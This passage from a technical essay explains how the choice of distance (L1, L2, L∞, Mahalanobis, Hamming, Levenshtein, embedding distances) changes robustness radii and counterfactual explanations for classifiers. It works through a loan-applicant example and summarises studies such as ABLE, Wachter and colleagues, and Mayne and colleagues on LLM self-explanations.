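Chapman-Rounds and colleagues tested this on a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. On 2,000 points, the weights from FIMAP and those from LIME had a mean cosine similarity of 0.936, where 1 means the same direction. LIME took 214 seconds to explain all the points, while FIMAP took 0.0132 seconds after 53.5 seconds of training. Once trained, FIMAP was about 16,000 times faster, which is four orders of magnitude rather than the five claimed in the paper. This speed would help a bank that has to explain thousands of decisions a day.

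Agreement with LIME doesn't establish that the moves are minimal, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues don't compare the moves' lengths with the true radius. The imitation can also be wrong. It agreed with the forest on 98.1% of test points for the crescents, but on only 88.2% for census data about income, which mix numbers and categories. One of the resulting moves changed a woman whom the forest had placed below $50,000 into a man placed above it, but also reduced her education from 9 years to 5. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suspect that this happened because of correlations between features in the forest's boundary. Restoring the 9 years would show whether the flip needed the reduction in education. If the label stays flipped, the move wasn't minimal.

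*ABLE* also uses moves to find weights, but learns a separate linear model for each input. It draws random points close to the input and, for each one, searches for a short change that pushes it across the classifier's boundary. A second search pushes the result back to the original side, which gives a pair of points close to the boundary, one on each side. A logistic regression fitted to all the pairs gives the feature weights, and the distance from the input to the regression's flat boundary estimates the radius.

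The tests covered six datasets and three types of neural network, with 100 inputs for each of the 18 combinations. Fidelity measured how well the linear model predicted the network's probabilities near the input, where 1 is perfect. The four versions of ABLE, which differ in how they search for the changes, averaged between 0.83 and 0.91. LIME averaged 0.50, and the best of its three improved variants averaged 0.61. The version of ABLE that uses PGD scored higher than LIME and all three variants in 15 of the 18 combinations.

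This comparison probably overstates ABLE's advantage, because each method's score came from points in its own neighbourhood. ABLE used a radius of 0.2, and a linear model generally fits better in a smaller region. But when ABLE's radius grew from 0.2 to 1, its average fidelity fell only from 0.908 to 0.890, so neighbourhood size may not explain most of the gap.

ABLE's advantage in stability was much smaller. When slight noise was added to the input, the overlap between the old and new lists of the five most important features averaged 0.90 to 0.93 for the versions of ABLE, 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME, a variant of LIME. ABLE's fastest version took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per explanation, about as long as LIME, and its slowest took 2 to 4 seconds.

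A single list of weights can still mislead where the boundary has a corner, as the second bank's does. Some random neighbours of the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 would cross the boundary at an income of 50 and others at a debt of 20. A line fitted to all the pairs would run roughly through (50, 30) and (40, 20) and give income and debt equal weight. The shortest way to this line is to earn 5 more and owe 5 less, but the bank would refuse that application too. She can tell from her restricted radii that splitting the change between income and debt doesn't help.

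## How the choice of distance changes the explanation

The refused applicant's minimal move depends on how the bank measures a change, even when her application and the bank's model stay the same. Under the L2 norm, she needs 2.4 thousand more income and 3.2 thousand less debt. Under the L1 norm, she needs 5 thousand less debt and no change in income. Under the L∞ norm, both figures have to improve by the same amount.

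### One formula for every norm

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, one formula gives the radius in any norm. Getting to the boundary means moving the score by |w·x + b|, so the radius depends on how far a change of length 1 can move it. The most it can move the score is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖* = max { w·d : ‖d‖ ≤ 1 }.

A change of length r moves the score by at most r × ‖w‖*, and at least one change of that length moves it by exactly this much. Therefore

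s(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a formula of this kind to fit planes that separate two sets of points. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove it for the whole family of Lp norms, which raise each feature's change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is therefore its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's. For the refused applicant, who is 20 points short, this gives:

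| Norm | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Radius | Minimal move (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 5 | (0, −5) |
| L2 | 5 | 4 | (2.4, −3.2) |
| L∞ | 7 | 20/7, about 2.86 | (2.86, −2.86) |

In the L1 norm, changing either feature by a thousand adds the same length, but a thousand of debt changes the score by 4 points and a thousand of income by only 3, so the shortest route is to change debt alone. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change, so once her debt has fallen by 2.86 thousand, raising her income by the same amount adds no length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that, between these extremes, each feature changes in proportion to its weight raised to the power q − 1. In the L4 norm, for example, her debt would change only about 10% more than her income.

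The L1 and L∞ norms can also produce ties that the L2 norm doesn't. If income and debt had equal weights, every way of splitting the change between them would have the same L1 length. In the L∞ norm, a feature with a weight of zero could change by up to the radius without making the move longer.

### A change of units

Suppose the bank starts recording debt in hundreds instead of thousands. The applicant's debt of 30 becomes 300 and the weight of debt becomes −0.4, so every applicant gets the same score as before. But the dual norm for L1 is now 3, the weight of income. Her L1 radius is 20/3, or about 6.67, and her minimal move is to earn 6.67 thousand more and leave her debt unchanged, which reverses the earlier explanation. The L2 move now also consists almost entirely of extra income, with 6.55 thousand more income and only 87 less debt.

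The reversal happens because a norm over several features determines how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another. When the bank records both figures in thousands, it implicitly treats a change of a thousand in debt as equal to a change of a thousand in income. When it records debt in hundreds instead, the debt change counts ten times as much as the income change. The L1 explanation switches from debt to income once the debt change counts more than 4/3 as much as the income change.

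Features like income and years in a job don't even have an obvious exchange rate to start from. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine a lender whose scaling makes $5,000 of annual income equal to one year in the job, and a competitor whose training data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender by earning $7,500 more or by staying in her job for another year. In the L1 norm, the extra income counts as 1.5 years at the first lender and 0.75 years at the second. So the first would tell her to stay in her job and the second to earn more, even if their models made the same decisions.

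### When rankings survive

If a bank only wants to know which of its refusals are the firmest, and its model has a single flat boundary, the choice of norm makes no difference. The dual norm is the same for every applicant, so changing the norm multiplies every radius by the same factor and keeps the refusals in the same order. At the example bank, this factor is 5/4 when switching from L2 to L1 and 5/7 when switching from L2 to L∞.

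With two boundaries, changing the norm can reverse which of two decisions is firmer. Suppose another bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50, and anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 60. It refuses Ann, who has an income of 47 and no savings, and Beth, who has an income of 30 and savings of 26. Ann's nearest boundary is the income threshold, which is 3 away in every norm because it involves only one feature. Beth is 4 short of the required sum, so her radius is 4/√2, or about 2.83, in the L2 norm and 4 in the L1 norm. Ann's refusal is therefore firmer than Beth's in L2 but less firm in L1.

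The norm can also determine which boundary is nearest to an applicant. An applicant with an income of 47 and savings of 9 is 3 short of the income threshold and 4 short of the threshold for the sum. Her minimal L1 move is 3 more income. Her minimal L2 move is 2 more income and 2 more savings, so only the L2 explanation includes savings.

The choice of norm can even change which model counts as robust. Prescott and colleagues consider data from a normal distribution that is equally spread in all directions, and a classifier whose errors have a fixed total probability. They ask which error region minimizes the probability that an input falls in it or close to it. In the L2 norm, any region with a flat boundary is optimal, whatever its direction. In Lp norms with p above 2, including L∞, a region with a flat boundary that depends on a single feature is optimal.

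When there are finitely many features, the choice of norm does not change which inputs are sensitive points. If inputs with other labels lie arbitrarily close to a given input in one norm, they also do in every other norm.

### How far apart the norms can be

For a change d to n features, the lengths satisfy

‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₁ ≤ √n × ‖d‖₂ and ‖d‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖d‖∞.

The radii obey the same inequalities, which are fairly informative when there are two features. For example, an L2 radius of 4 implies an L1 radius between 4 and 5.66 and an L∞ radius between 2.83 and 4.

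When there are many features, the radius under one distance barely constrains the radius under another. For an image with 150,528 values, √n is about 388, so if the L2 radius is 1, the L1 radius can be anywhere from 1 to 388. All three radii are equal if the boundary depends on only one value. If the boundary gives every value the same weight, the L1 radius is 388 times the L2 radius, and the L2 radius is 388 times the L∞ radius.

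A certified radius in one norm may guarantee very little in another. A proof that no change of L2 length 1 can alter the label also covers every change of L1 length 1. But it covers L∞ changes only up to 1/388, or about 0.0026, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

### Scaling by the spread of the data

The usual remedy for arbitrary units is to divide each feature by a measure of how much it varies in the training data. If the bank records debt in hundreds instead of thousands, the change in debt and the spread of debts both become ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same. Standardisation divides by the standard deviation. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) mentions two alternatives, the range and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of people's distances from the median value.

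The MAD is much less sensitive to extreme values than the standard deviation. If five customers earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, the standard deviation is about 14 thousand and the MAD is 10 thousand. If the last customer earned a million instead, the standard deviation would be about 382 thousand, but the MAD would still be 10 thousand. But if more than half of the customers share the same value, such as zero savings, the MAD is zero and dividing by it is impossible.

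Wachter and colleagues recommended the L1 norm with each feature divided by its MAD, and according to Barocas and colleagues, most of the literature on counterfactuals has followed them. The network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades shows how much the choice of distance can matter. It predicted a below-average result for a student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance test score of 18.3. With plain L2 distance, the search reached an average prediction by raising the test score to 20.6 and the grade average to 8.4, though grade averages normally go up to about 4. For another student, whose prediction was above average, the search lowered the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6.

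The plain distance treated one grade point as equal to one test point, although test scores vary far more. After scaling by the standard deviation, the first student's move ended at a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1. With the L1 norm and the MAD, his grade average stayed at 2.7 and only his test score rose, to 34.9. The changes of race for black students appeared with all three distances, so the evidence that the network used race depended much less on the choice of distance than the advice about grades did.

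Scaling by spread makes an applicant's explanation depend on other people's incomes and debts. Suppose incomes at the example bank have a MAD of 10 thousand and debts a MAD of 5 thousand. The refused applicant needs either 6.67 thousand more income, a scaled distance of 0.67, or 5 thousand less debt, a scaled distance of 1, so her minimal move is to earn more. If the MADs were swapped, the distances would be 1.33 and 0.5, and her minimal move would be to owe less, even though her own figures and the scoring formula would be unchanged.

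*Latent-CF* (2020) points out that dividing by the MAD encourages changes to features that vary in the training set and discourages changes to those that vary little. That is reasonable if variation between people indicates how easily one person could change, but often it doesn't. For example, age varies widely among loan applicants, although none of them can get younger.

### Distances that follow correlations

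Scaling features separately ignores the fact that they tend to vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account through the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together:

d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − x′) ).

Mahalanobis distance treats a change as short if it follows the usual pattern in the data and long if it goes against that pattern. *FOCUS* (2019), a method for explaining collections of decision trees, can use Mahalanobis, L1, L2 or cosine distance. Cosine distance measures only changes in the proportions between features.

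For a linear classifier, the Mahalanobis radius is |w·x + b| / √(wᵀCw). The denominator is the standard deviation of the score among all applicants, so the radius is the number of standard deviations between the applicant's score and the boundary. This is a natural measure of how firm a refusal is.

The minimal move is less natural when the distance accounts for correlation. Suppose income and debt both have a standard deviation of 10 thousand and a correlation of 0.8, because people who earn more can borrow more. The refused applicant's minimal move is then to owe 5.5 thousand less and also earn 0.7 thousand less. If her income stayed the same, a smaller fall in debt would be enough to reach the boundary. But people with lower debts tend to have lower incomes, so a joint fall counts as a shorter move. Barocas and colleagues report a common-sense rule that an explanation should never recommend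 making less money, which this one would break. The move describes a typical person on the boundary better than it describes why the applicant was refused.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* that, for a linear model with normally distributed data, using plain L2 distance assumes that counterfactuals scatter evenly in all directions around the original input before we consider the prediction, regardless of where real cases lie. Under this assumption, minimising the usual sum of prediction error and squared L2 distance is the same as finding the most probable counterfactual. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives a medical example of what can go wrong, in which the nearest counterfactual changes a patient's height by 3 metres.

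Williams and colleagues assume instead that the original and the counterfactual both come from the data distribution, with a similarity α between 0 and 1. They hold unchangeable features such as race fixed by making their values in the two cases perfectly correlated. Under this model, the most probable counterfactual before considering the prediction is μ + α(x − μ), where μ is the average case. If the average applicant earns 50, the refused applicant earns 40, and α is 0.9, the search for her counterfactual starts from an income of 41. This keeps counterfactuals realistic, but it no longer measures distance from her application, because the application isn't the closest point to itself. The robustness radius therefore has no clear meaning.

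### Counting the changed features

A distance can also count the changed features. Researchers call this count the L0 "norm", although it isn't a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count. On its own it is a poor distance for explaining a decision, because it ignores the size of each change. The refused applicant's L0 radius is 1, since changing her debt is enough, but an applicant who needs a change ten times as large in a single feature also has a radius of 1. Earning 7 thousand more and earning 7 million more also count as equally small changes.

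Laugel and colleagues add a penalty γ for each changed feature, so the quantity to minimise is ‖d‖₂ + γ‖d‖₀. For the refused applicant, this quantity is 4 + 2γ for the L2 move and 5 + γ for reducing debt alone. The explanation therefore includes both features if γ is below 1 and only debt if γ is above 1. At γ = 1, the value Laugel and colleagues used in their test on news articles, the two moves tie. The penalty sets how much longer a move can be in exchange for changing one fewer feature, and it also depends on the units.

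The L1 norm gives short lists without such a penalty, but it doesn't count features. If paying off a thousand in debt added only slightly more points than earning a thousand more, the L1 norm would still put the whole change on debt, and retraining that changed the model slightly could move it all to income.

### What a change costs the person

Barocas and colleagues argue that comparing changes in different features requires an external point of reference, and that the most sensible one is how much money, effort or time each change would take. An applicant might qualify for a loan by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for six more months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, she would do better to wait. If she needs the loan now and can get a better-paid job immediately, income is the more useful feature to mention. But changing jobs would reset her length of employment,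 which could disqualify her again. A norm that adds up a separate term for each feature can't represent this interaction.

A change can also be harder in one direction than in the other. For example, losing a thousand of income is usually easier than gaining it. A metric can't capture this difference because it must give the same distance in both directions. Huang uses a more general "perturbation gauge", which only has to be zero for no change and no larger for a direct change than the total for the same change made in stages. Under such a gauge, a refused applicant and an approved one could be at the same L2 distance from the decision boundary and still have very different radii.

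*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested whether weighting features by how hard they are to change helps predict which changes people prefer. In its pilot study, 20 online workers each compared 20 pairs of changes that would have turned a loan refusal into an approval. The features were income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested. One option in each pair had the smaller plain L1 distance, with each feature divided by its range, and the other had the smaller weighted distance. The researchers chose the weights based on how hard they thought each feature was to change. Participants chose the option with the smaller plain distance about 64% of the time, so the weighted distance predicted their choices worse than chance. Since the study included only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, the 64% doesn't show how well plain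 distance predicts preferences in general.

The researchers' guesses failed partly because people disagreed. One participant thought a credit score was the second-easiest of the five features to change, and another thought it was the hardest. In the main study, 41 people each made 25 choices, and a statistical model used these to estimate each person's weights. In 15 new pairs, they chose the option with the smaller distance under their own weights over the one with the smaller plain distance 80.2% of the time.

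Many participants also had limits that no weight can express. One would not consider any credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. A model that combined such limits with personal weights predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but the researchers had built it from the same data. All the choices were hypothetical, and many participants came from student mailing lists and personal contacts, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real borrowers.

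*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard measures with people's ratings of explanations on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and depended strongly on the dataset, so a measure that matches people's judgements for loans may not match them on other datasets.

### Images and the model's own outputs

Pixel distances match human perception poorly. If a fine chessboard pattern of black and white pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, but the picture looks the same. *CERTIFAI* (2019) therefore uses a scaled L1 distance for numerical tables and structural similarity (SSIM) for images. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a higher value means two images look more alike. With a perceptual distance, a harmless shift is less likely to count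 as a large change, but adversarial images still stay close to the originals.

Another approach is to base the distance on the model. De and Säfken, in *The Myth of Robust Classes*, reject pixel norms because these norms do not reflect how the model's predictions respond to a change. Their Fisher–Rao distance measures each small change along a path by how much it alters the model's label probabilities, and adds up these amounts.

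For a two-label logistic model, the Fisher–Rao distance from an input with probability p to the boundary is |2 arcsin(√p) − π/2|. Dividing the example bank's scoring formula by 10 leaves every L2 radius the same but reduces the refused applicant's Fisher–Rao radius from 1.57 to 0.87. The Fisher–Rao distance therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its decisions.

Fisher–Rao length also can't single out one move. Earning 6.67 thousand more and owing 5 thousand less both take her score to 0, so they have the same Fisher–Rao length, as does every mixture of the two. De and Säfken's algorithm adds a small constant term to keep the calculation stable, which gives some length to changes that the model ignores. For this applicant, the added term would select the same direction as L2.

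De and Säfken tested their method on one classifier for CIFAR-10 images and recorded 3,659 paths on which the label changed. As a stand-in for the full distance, they added up the changes in the gap between the scores of two labels. Cats needed the smallest total on average, about 42, and airplanes the largest, about 163. They note that the classes their method found vulnerable also need smaller L2 changes, so the broad ranking of classes seems to be similar under both distances. Many paths towards one label ended at another, often "truck". They suspect that some classes look robust only because the model assigns them a large share of all possible images.

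### Is there a right distance?

The problem of choosing a distance is older than machine learning. Many philosophers analyse "if she had owed less, she would have got the loan" as a claim about the possible worlds most similar to ours, but they have never agreed on how to measure similarity. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) applies this analysis to classifiers and measures similarity with a norm on the space of features, so the same disagreement applies to the choice of norm.

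One response is that the right distance depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. Suppose the refused applicant wants to know whether a mistake in her file could have caused the refusal. If the bank knows debts to within 0.1 thousand but incomes only to within 5, an error of 6.67 in her income is far more plausible than an error of 5 in her debt. The bank should then measure each change against the size of likely errors and mention income. If she instead wants to reapply and finds it easier to pay off debt than to raise her income, the bank should mention debt.

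Even with a fixed purpose, assumptions about the errors can affect the results. Scher and Trügler ran their test with random errors twice, first with independent errors of equal size and then with randomly chosen correlations between them, keeping the total variance the same. The results hardly changed for the radar signals but changed noticeably for the irises. A bank would have to test whether its own explanations are sensitive to such assumptions.

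Barocas and colleagues show that the purposes of an explanation can also conflict. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know the easiest changes to make, but one who suspects discrimination may need to know about the features she can't change. A distance based on how hard features are to change would hide those. The bank also doesn't know how hard a change would be for each applicant, and could find out only by prying into her health, family and plans. If it guesses instead, it gains the power to choose the explanation that suits it best.

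The bank could avoid choosing a distance by reporting several moves. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package, argues that a set of explanations is more likely to include one that fits preferences the user hasn't stated. The bank could tell the refused applicant "6.67 thousand more income, or 5 thousand less debt", which requires no exchange rate between income and debt. It could also report every combination of *a* thousand more income and *b* thousand less debt with 3*a* + 4*b* = 20. Any distance that increases whenever *a* or *b* increases will select a move from this list. But the list also reveals the ratio of the model's weights, and Barocas and colleagues expect that lenders will resist explanations that eventually reveal the model. With fifty features, the list would also be far too long to read.

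A sceptic could object, with some force, that an explanation the bank can change by changing its units isn't an explanation of the model at all. By weighting the two features in the L2 norm, the bank can make any mixture of more income and less debt on that list the minimal move. If it would rather not discuss how it treats debt, it can choose weights that nearly remove debt from the explanation. Whether an applicant is told "You were refused because of your debt" therefore depends on the bank's choice of weights as well as on the model and the application.

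But the sceptic's argument doesn't affect the truth of the individual statements. Whatever the norm, the applicant would have got the loan with 5 thousand less debt. It's also true that no change with an L2 length below 4 would have been enough, with both figures in thousands. The choice of distance determines which of many true statements the bank selects as describing the smallest change. If the bank publishes its distance before it decides any applications, it can't tailor the selection to her case, and she can work out which statement it would have selected with a different exchange rate.

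## Inputs that are not numbers

Loan applications also contain answers that aren't quantities, such as whether the applicant rents her home. The robustness radius is easy to extend to such inputs, because its definition requires only a metric. A sensitive move has to end at an input with s = 0, which has inputs of another label arbitrarily close to it. If any two inputs are at least some fixed distance apart, every radius is at least that distance, and there is nowhere for a sensitive move to end. (Numbers in a computer also have gaps between them, because of rounding, but these are usually too small to matter here.)

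Suppose a classifier takes three yes/no features, written as 1 and 0, and returns the majority value. The distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ (the Hamming distance). From (1,1,1), changing one feature leaves a majority of 1s, but changing two flips the label, so the robustness radius s is 2. From (1,1,0), changing either of the 1s flips the label, so s = 1. The radius is also 2 at (0,0,0) and 1 at the remaining inputs. No input has a radius below 1, so there are no sensitive moves.

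### Steps instead of a boundary

A natural fix is to call an input sensitive if a single allowed step changes its label. If a step changes one feature, the six inputs that mix 1s and 0s are sensitive. The minimal move from (1,1,1) is then to change any one feature, so it has length 1, although the radius is 2.

For yes/no features and the Hamming distance, this minimal move is always one step shorter than the radius s(x). The radius falls by at most 1 with each step and equals 1 at a sensitive input, so the move takes at least s(x) − 1 steps. That many steps are enough, because a shortest path to an input with another label reaches a sensitive input one step before it ends.

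The repaired move is less informative than the original. After moving from (1,1,1) to (0,1,1), changing the second or third feature flips the label, but changing the first only undoes the move. A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount, so no gradient gives a direction. Ties for the shortest move are common with yes/no features, though rare with continuous inputs and Euclidean distance. For example, (1,1,1) has three equally short moves.

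If there are finitely many inputs, one of those with another label is nearest to x, and its distance from x is exactly s(x). The problem of reaching a boundary without crossing it doesn't arise, so reporting this nearest input is simpler than reporting a repaired move. It also gives a clearer explanation: "Two of your three answers would have had to be different" is easier to understand than "one different answer would have made your result sensitive".

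The Hamming radius is also the size of the smallest set of features whose values can be changed to flip the label. This follows from a result Izza and Marques-Silva prove about contrastive explanations. They also point out that when any one feature may change, only a constant classifier can be robust at every input with categorical features. As with continuous inputs, this is because a chain of allowed steps connects any two inputs, provided every combination of values is possible.

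### Whole numbers and grades

Suppose the example bank accepts figures only in whole thousands. The refused applicant's L2 move was 2.4 thousand more income and 3.2 thousand less debt. Rounding this to 2 and 3 leaves her 2 points short. The nearest approved application has 3 thousand more income and 3 thousand less debt, which gives her 1 point more than she needs. Her radius rises from 4 to √18, or about 4.24, and the explanation gives income and debt equal weight. Her L1 radius stays at 5, because that move, 5 thousand less debt, was already in whole thousands.

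Grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no obvious spacing. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 makes the two gaps equal, while 1, 2 and 10 makes the second gap eight times the first. Counting the steps between two grades avoids arbitrary codes, but it still treats every step as equally large.

### Unordered categories

Categories without an order need a different code, because numbering them would make some pairs closer than others for no reason. The usual solution is one-hot coding, which gives each category its own feature. Renting becomes (1,0,0), owning becomes (0,1,0) and living with family becomes (0,0,1). Any two categories are then √2 apart in the L2 norm.

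One-hot coding creates points between the categories that describe nobody. Suppose three features encode renting, owning and living with family, and a model approves anyone whose score, the second feature minus the other two, is at least 0. A person who rents scores −1. The formula for linear classifiers gives a radius of 1/√3, or about 0.58, and a move to (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which would mean two-thirds renting, one-third owning and minus one-third living with family. The nearest real category with another label is owning, at a distance of about 1.41.

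The figure of 0.58 is still a correct lower bound, because if no point within a given distance has a different label, no point that encodes a real category within that distance does either. Certified radii for continuous inputs therefore remain valid for one-hot categories, though they may be much too low. However, a move found by treating the inputs as continuous may not describe a possible person.

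### Mixed tables

A table with both numbers and categories needs a distance that combines them. A common choice is Gower's distance, which averages the differences across features. For a number, the difference is the size of the change divided by the feature's range. For a category, it is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes.

Gower's distance sets how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another, but not always sensibly. Suppose incomes at the example bank span 100 thousand and debts 50 thousand, and owning a home adds 20 points to the score. The refused applicant, who rents, could have got the loan with 6.67 thousand more income, at a distance of 0.022, or by owning a home, at a distance of 0.333. A change of housing counts as much as 100 thousand of income, so the minimal move would change only income. The same would happen if the category were gender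 and men got the 20 extra points, so a search for the smallest change could easily miss discrimination.

In mixed tables, the radius can also differ from the length of the original sensitive move. Suppose distance is the L2 length of the change in income and debt, plus 1 if housing changes, and owning a home adds 30 points to the score. The applicant would get the loan if she owned a home and nothing else changed, so her radius is 1. But her score would then be 10, which is not on the boundary. The nearest point with s = 0 is 3 away, where she owns a home, earns 1.2 thousand less and owes 1.6 thousand more. This minimal sensitive move includes making her finances worse, so the nearest approved application is a much better explanation.

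If a table has few enough possible inputs, one can find this nearest input by trying them all, even when the classifier is a large language model. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this for seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three tables with 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs each, described every input in words, and asked each model for a yes-or-no prediction about income, house price or heart disease. The predictions gave them each model's complete decision regions.

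The models were then asked which change to an input would have altered their own prediction. On average, only 2.89% of their answers were a nearest input with the other label, as measured by Gower's distance. The models usually suggested changes far larger than necessary. When o3 had to describe a house that it would classify as priced above the threshold, it chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

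Asking explicitly for the smallest change raised the share of exact answers to 14.9%, but many suggestions no longer changed the prediction. On the income table, the share that did fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable predictions don't explain this drop, because when Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under all of them. Newer models may do better, but a bank that uses a language model should compute the smallest change that would lead to approval instead of asking the model for it.

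### Removing words from a document

For text, the simplest change to define is deleting words. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation of a document's label as an irreducible set of its words whose removal changes the label. Irreducible means that removing only some of the words in the set doesn't change the label.

An irreducible set isn't always the smallest possible. Suppose a spam filter starts at −5.5 and adds 5 points for "free", 3 for "winner", 2 for "prize" and 2 for "click". A message with all four words scores 6.5, and any positive score means spam. Removing "free" and "winner" takes away 8 points and changes the label. Removing "winner", "prize" and "click" takes away 7 points and also changes it. Removing only two of these three words takes away at most 5 points, which isn't enough to change the label, so this set is also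 irreducible even though it has three words instead of two.

The size of the smallest set is a Hamming radius that counts only deletions. For a linear model, removing the words with the largest contributions first always finds a smallest set. For other models, Martens and Provost use a search that repeatedly extends the most promising combination of words, but this search may not find a smallest set.

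They tested this on web pages that advertisers might want to avoid because of adult content, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With explanations limited to 30 words, they found at least one for 84% of the pages that a linear model had flagged, and the smallest explanation for a page averaged 15.1 words. For a non-linear model the figures were 82% and 11.1 words, but finding the first explanation took almost three minutes instead of about three seconds. A list of the linear model's most heavily weighted words was much less useful, because it had to include more than 2,000 words before it contained a full explanation for even half of the pages.

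Pages that the linear model had flagged by mistake needed 9.2 word deletions on average, compared with 15.3 for correctly flagged pages. So a small radius was a sign of a less reliable decision in this case, though the comparison leaves out pages that needed more than 30 deletions.

Deletion works less well for explaining why a page was not flagged, usually because the page contains none of the many word combinations that would have led to a flag. Deletion can help when the model misses a page it should have flagged, because some of the page's words may have outweighed the evidence for a flag. The model missed one adult page that it would have flagged without the words "watch" and "bikini".

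### Editing characters and rewriting sentences

The Levenshtein distance is a metric on text. It is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, recommends it because the usual norms don't apply directly to text. Deleting words doesn't give a metric, because deletion alone can't turn every sentence into every other.

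The method of dividing a gap between scores by a limit on how fast it can change also works for text under Levenshtein distance. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) compute a limit on how much a single edit can change the gap between two labels' scores in a convolutional network. If the smallest gap is 2.7 and one edit changes it by at most 1, the nearest text with another label is at least 3 edits away, because distances are whole numbers.

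Their network classified 74.8% of news articles by topic correctly. For 38.8% of the articles, the method proved that the network's answer was correct and would stay correct after any one edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.9%. Checking every text one edit away, up to 85,686 per article, gave the exact figure of 62.1% for one edit. This check took about 29 seconds per article, compared with a hundredth of a second for the proof, and two edits produce far too many texts to check.

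Training for these guarantees lowers accuracy. Ordinary training gave about 87% accuracy on sentences from film reviews but no certified sentences. Training for certification gave 67% accuracy and certified 7% of the sentences against one edit. The networks also had only one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the method doesn't yet cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer has no overall limit on how fast its scores can change, and it usually reads text in groups of characters, which a single edit can rearrange.

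Levenshtein distance also has little to do with meaning. "I can now pay" and "I can not pay" are one edit apart, while two sentences with the same meaning may share hardly any words. *perturber* (2026) lists twelve questions that a language model answered correctly until someone made a harmless edit, such as doubling a space or adding a typo. If doubling a space changes the answer, the radius is 1 and the minimal explanation is the extra space, which is accurate but as unhelpful as a faint pattern of noise that changes an image classifier's decision.

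Replacing whole words gives more readable changes, but an exact search is rarely possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are almost 5 × 10¹¹ ways to replace two words in a sentence of 20. Researchers therefore often have a language model rewrite the text and then measure how much it changed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) divides the number of edits by the length of the longer of the two texts. These distances are upper bounds on the radius because, as the paper warns, the rewrites may not be the smallest possible changes.

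Changing the words that seem most important isn't always the best way to change a text's label. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise a text repeatedly, using feedback on its earlier attempts. Feedback that pointed to the important words changed the label less often than other kinds did. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, changing only these words often wasn't enough. This makes sense because the label depends on how the two sentences relate, not just on a few words.

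### Distances between embeddings

Many text classifiers first turn a sentence into an embedding, which should put sentences with similar meanings close together. The methods for numerical inputs then apply to the embedding. But there are only finitely many sentences of a given length, so their embeddings are isolated points in a continuous space. A minimal move will usually end at a point that is not the embedding of any sentence. There is also no general way to turn an embedding back into text, so a person can't tell what the move means.

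Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much this matters for two small classifiers that use embeddings with 30 numbers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. The team drew a cube around each training sentence in the target class and tried to prove that the label was constant inside it. They also generated many variants of these sentences, with typos, changed words and rephrasings, and counted how many fell inside any of the cubes.

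| Classifier | Largest change to each number | Cubes proved constant | Variants inside the cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Medical queries | 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |

The small cubes were easy to certify because they contained almost no other sentences. For medical queries, only 10 of 11,209 variants fell inside them. A certified radius in an embedding space can therefore be correct and still apply to almost no other sentences. Casadio and colleagues got better results on both measures by drawing boxes around a sentence and its variants, so that the boxes follow the directions in which real sentences differ.

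Even a box that contains other sentences can be misleading, because an embedding may put sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the other party is human, which a language model rephrased as a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If both fall in the same certified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

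### Perturbing the model's probabilities

One can also test robustness by changing the model while keeping the input fixed. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ask how much a classifier's learned probabilities could change before its prediction changed. This requires no distance between inputs, so it works as well for categories as for numbers that take a limited set of values.

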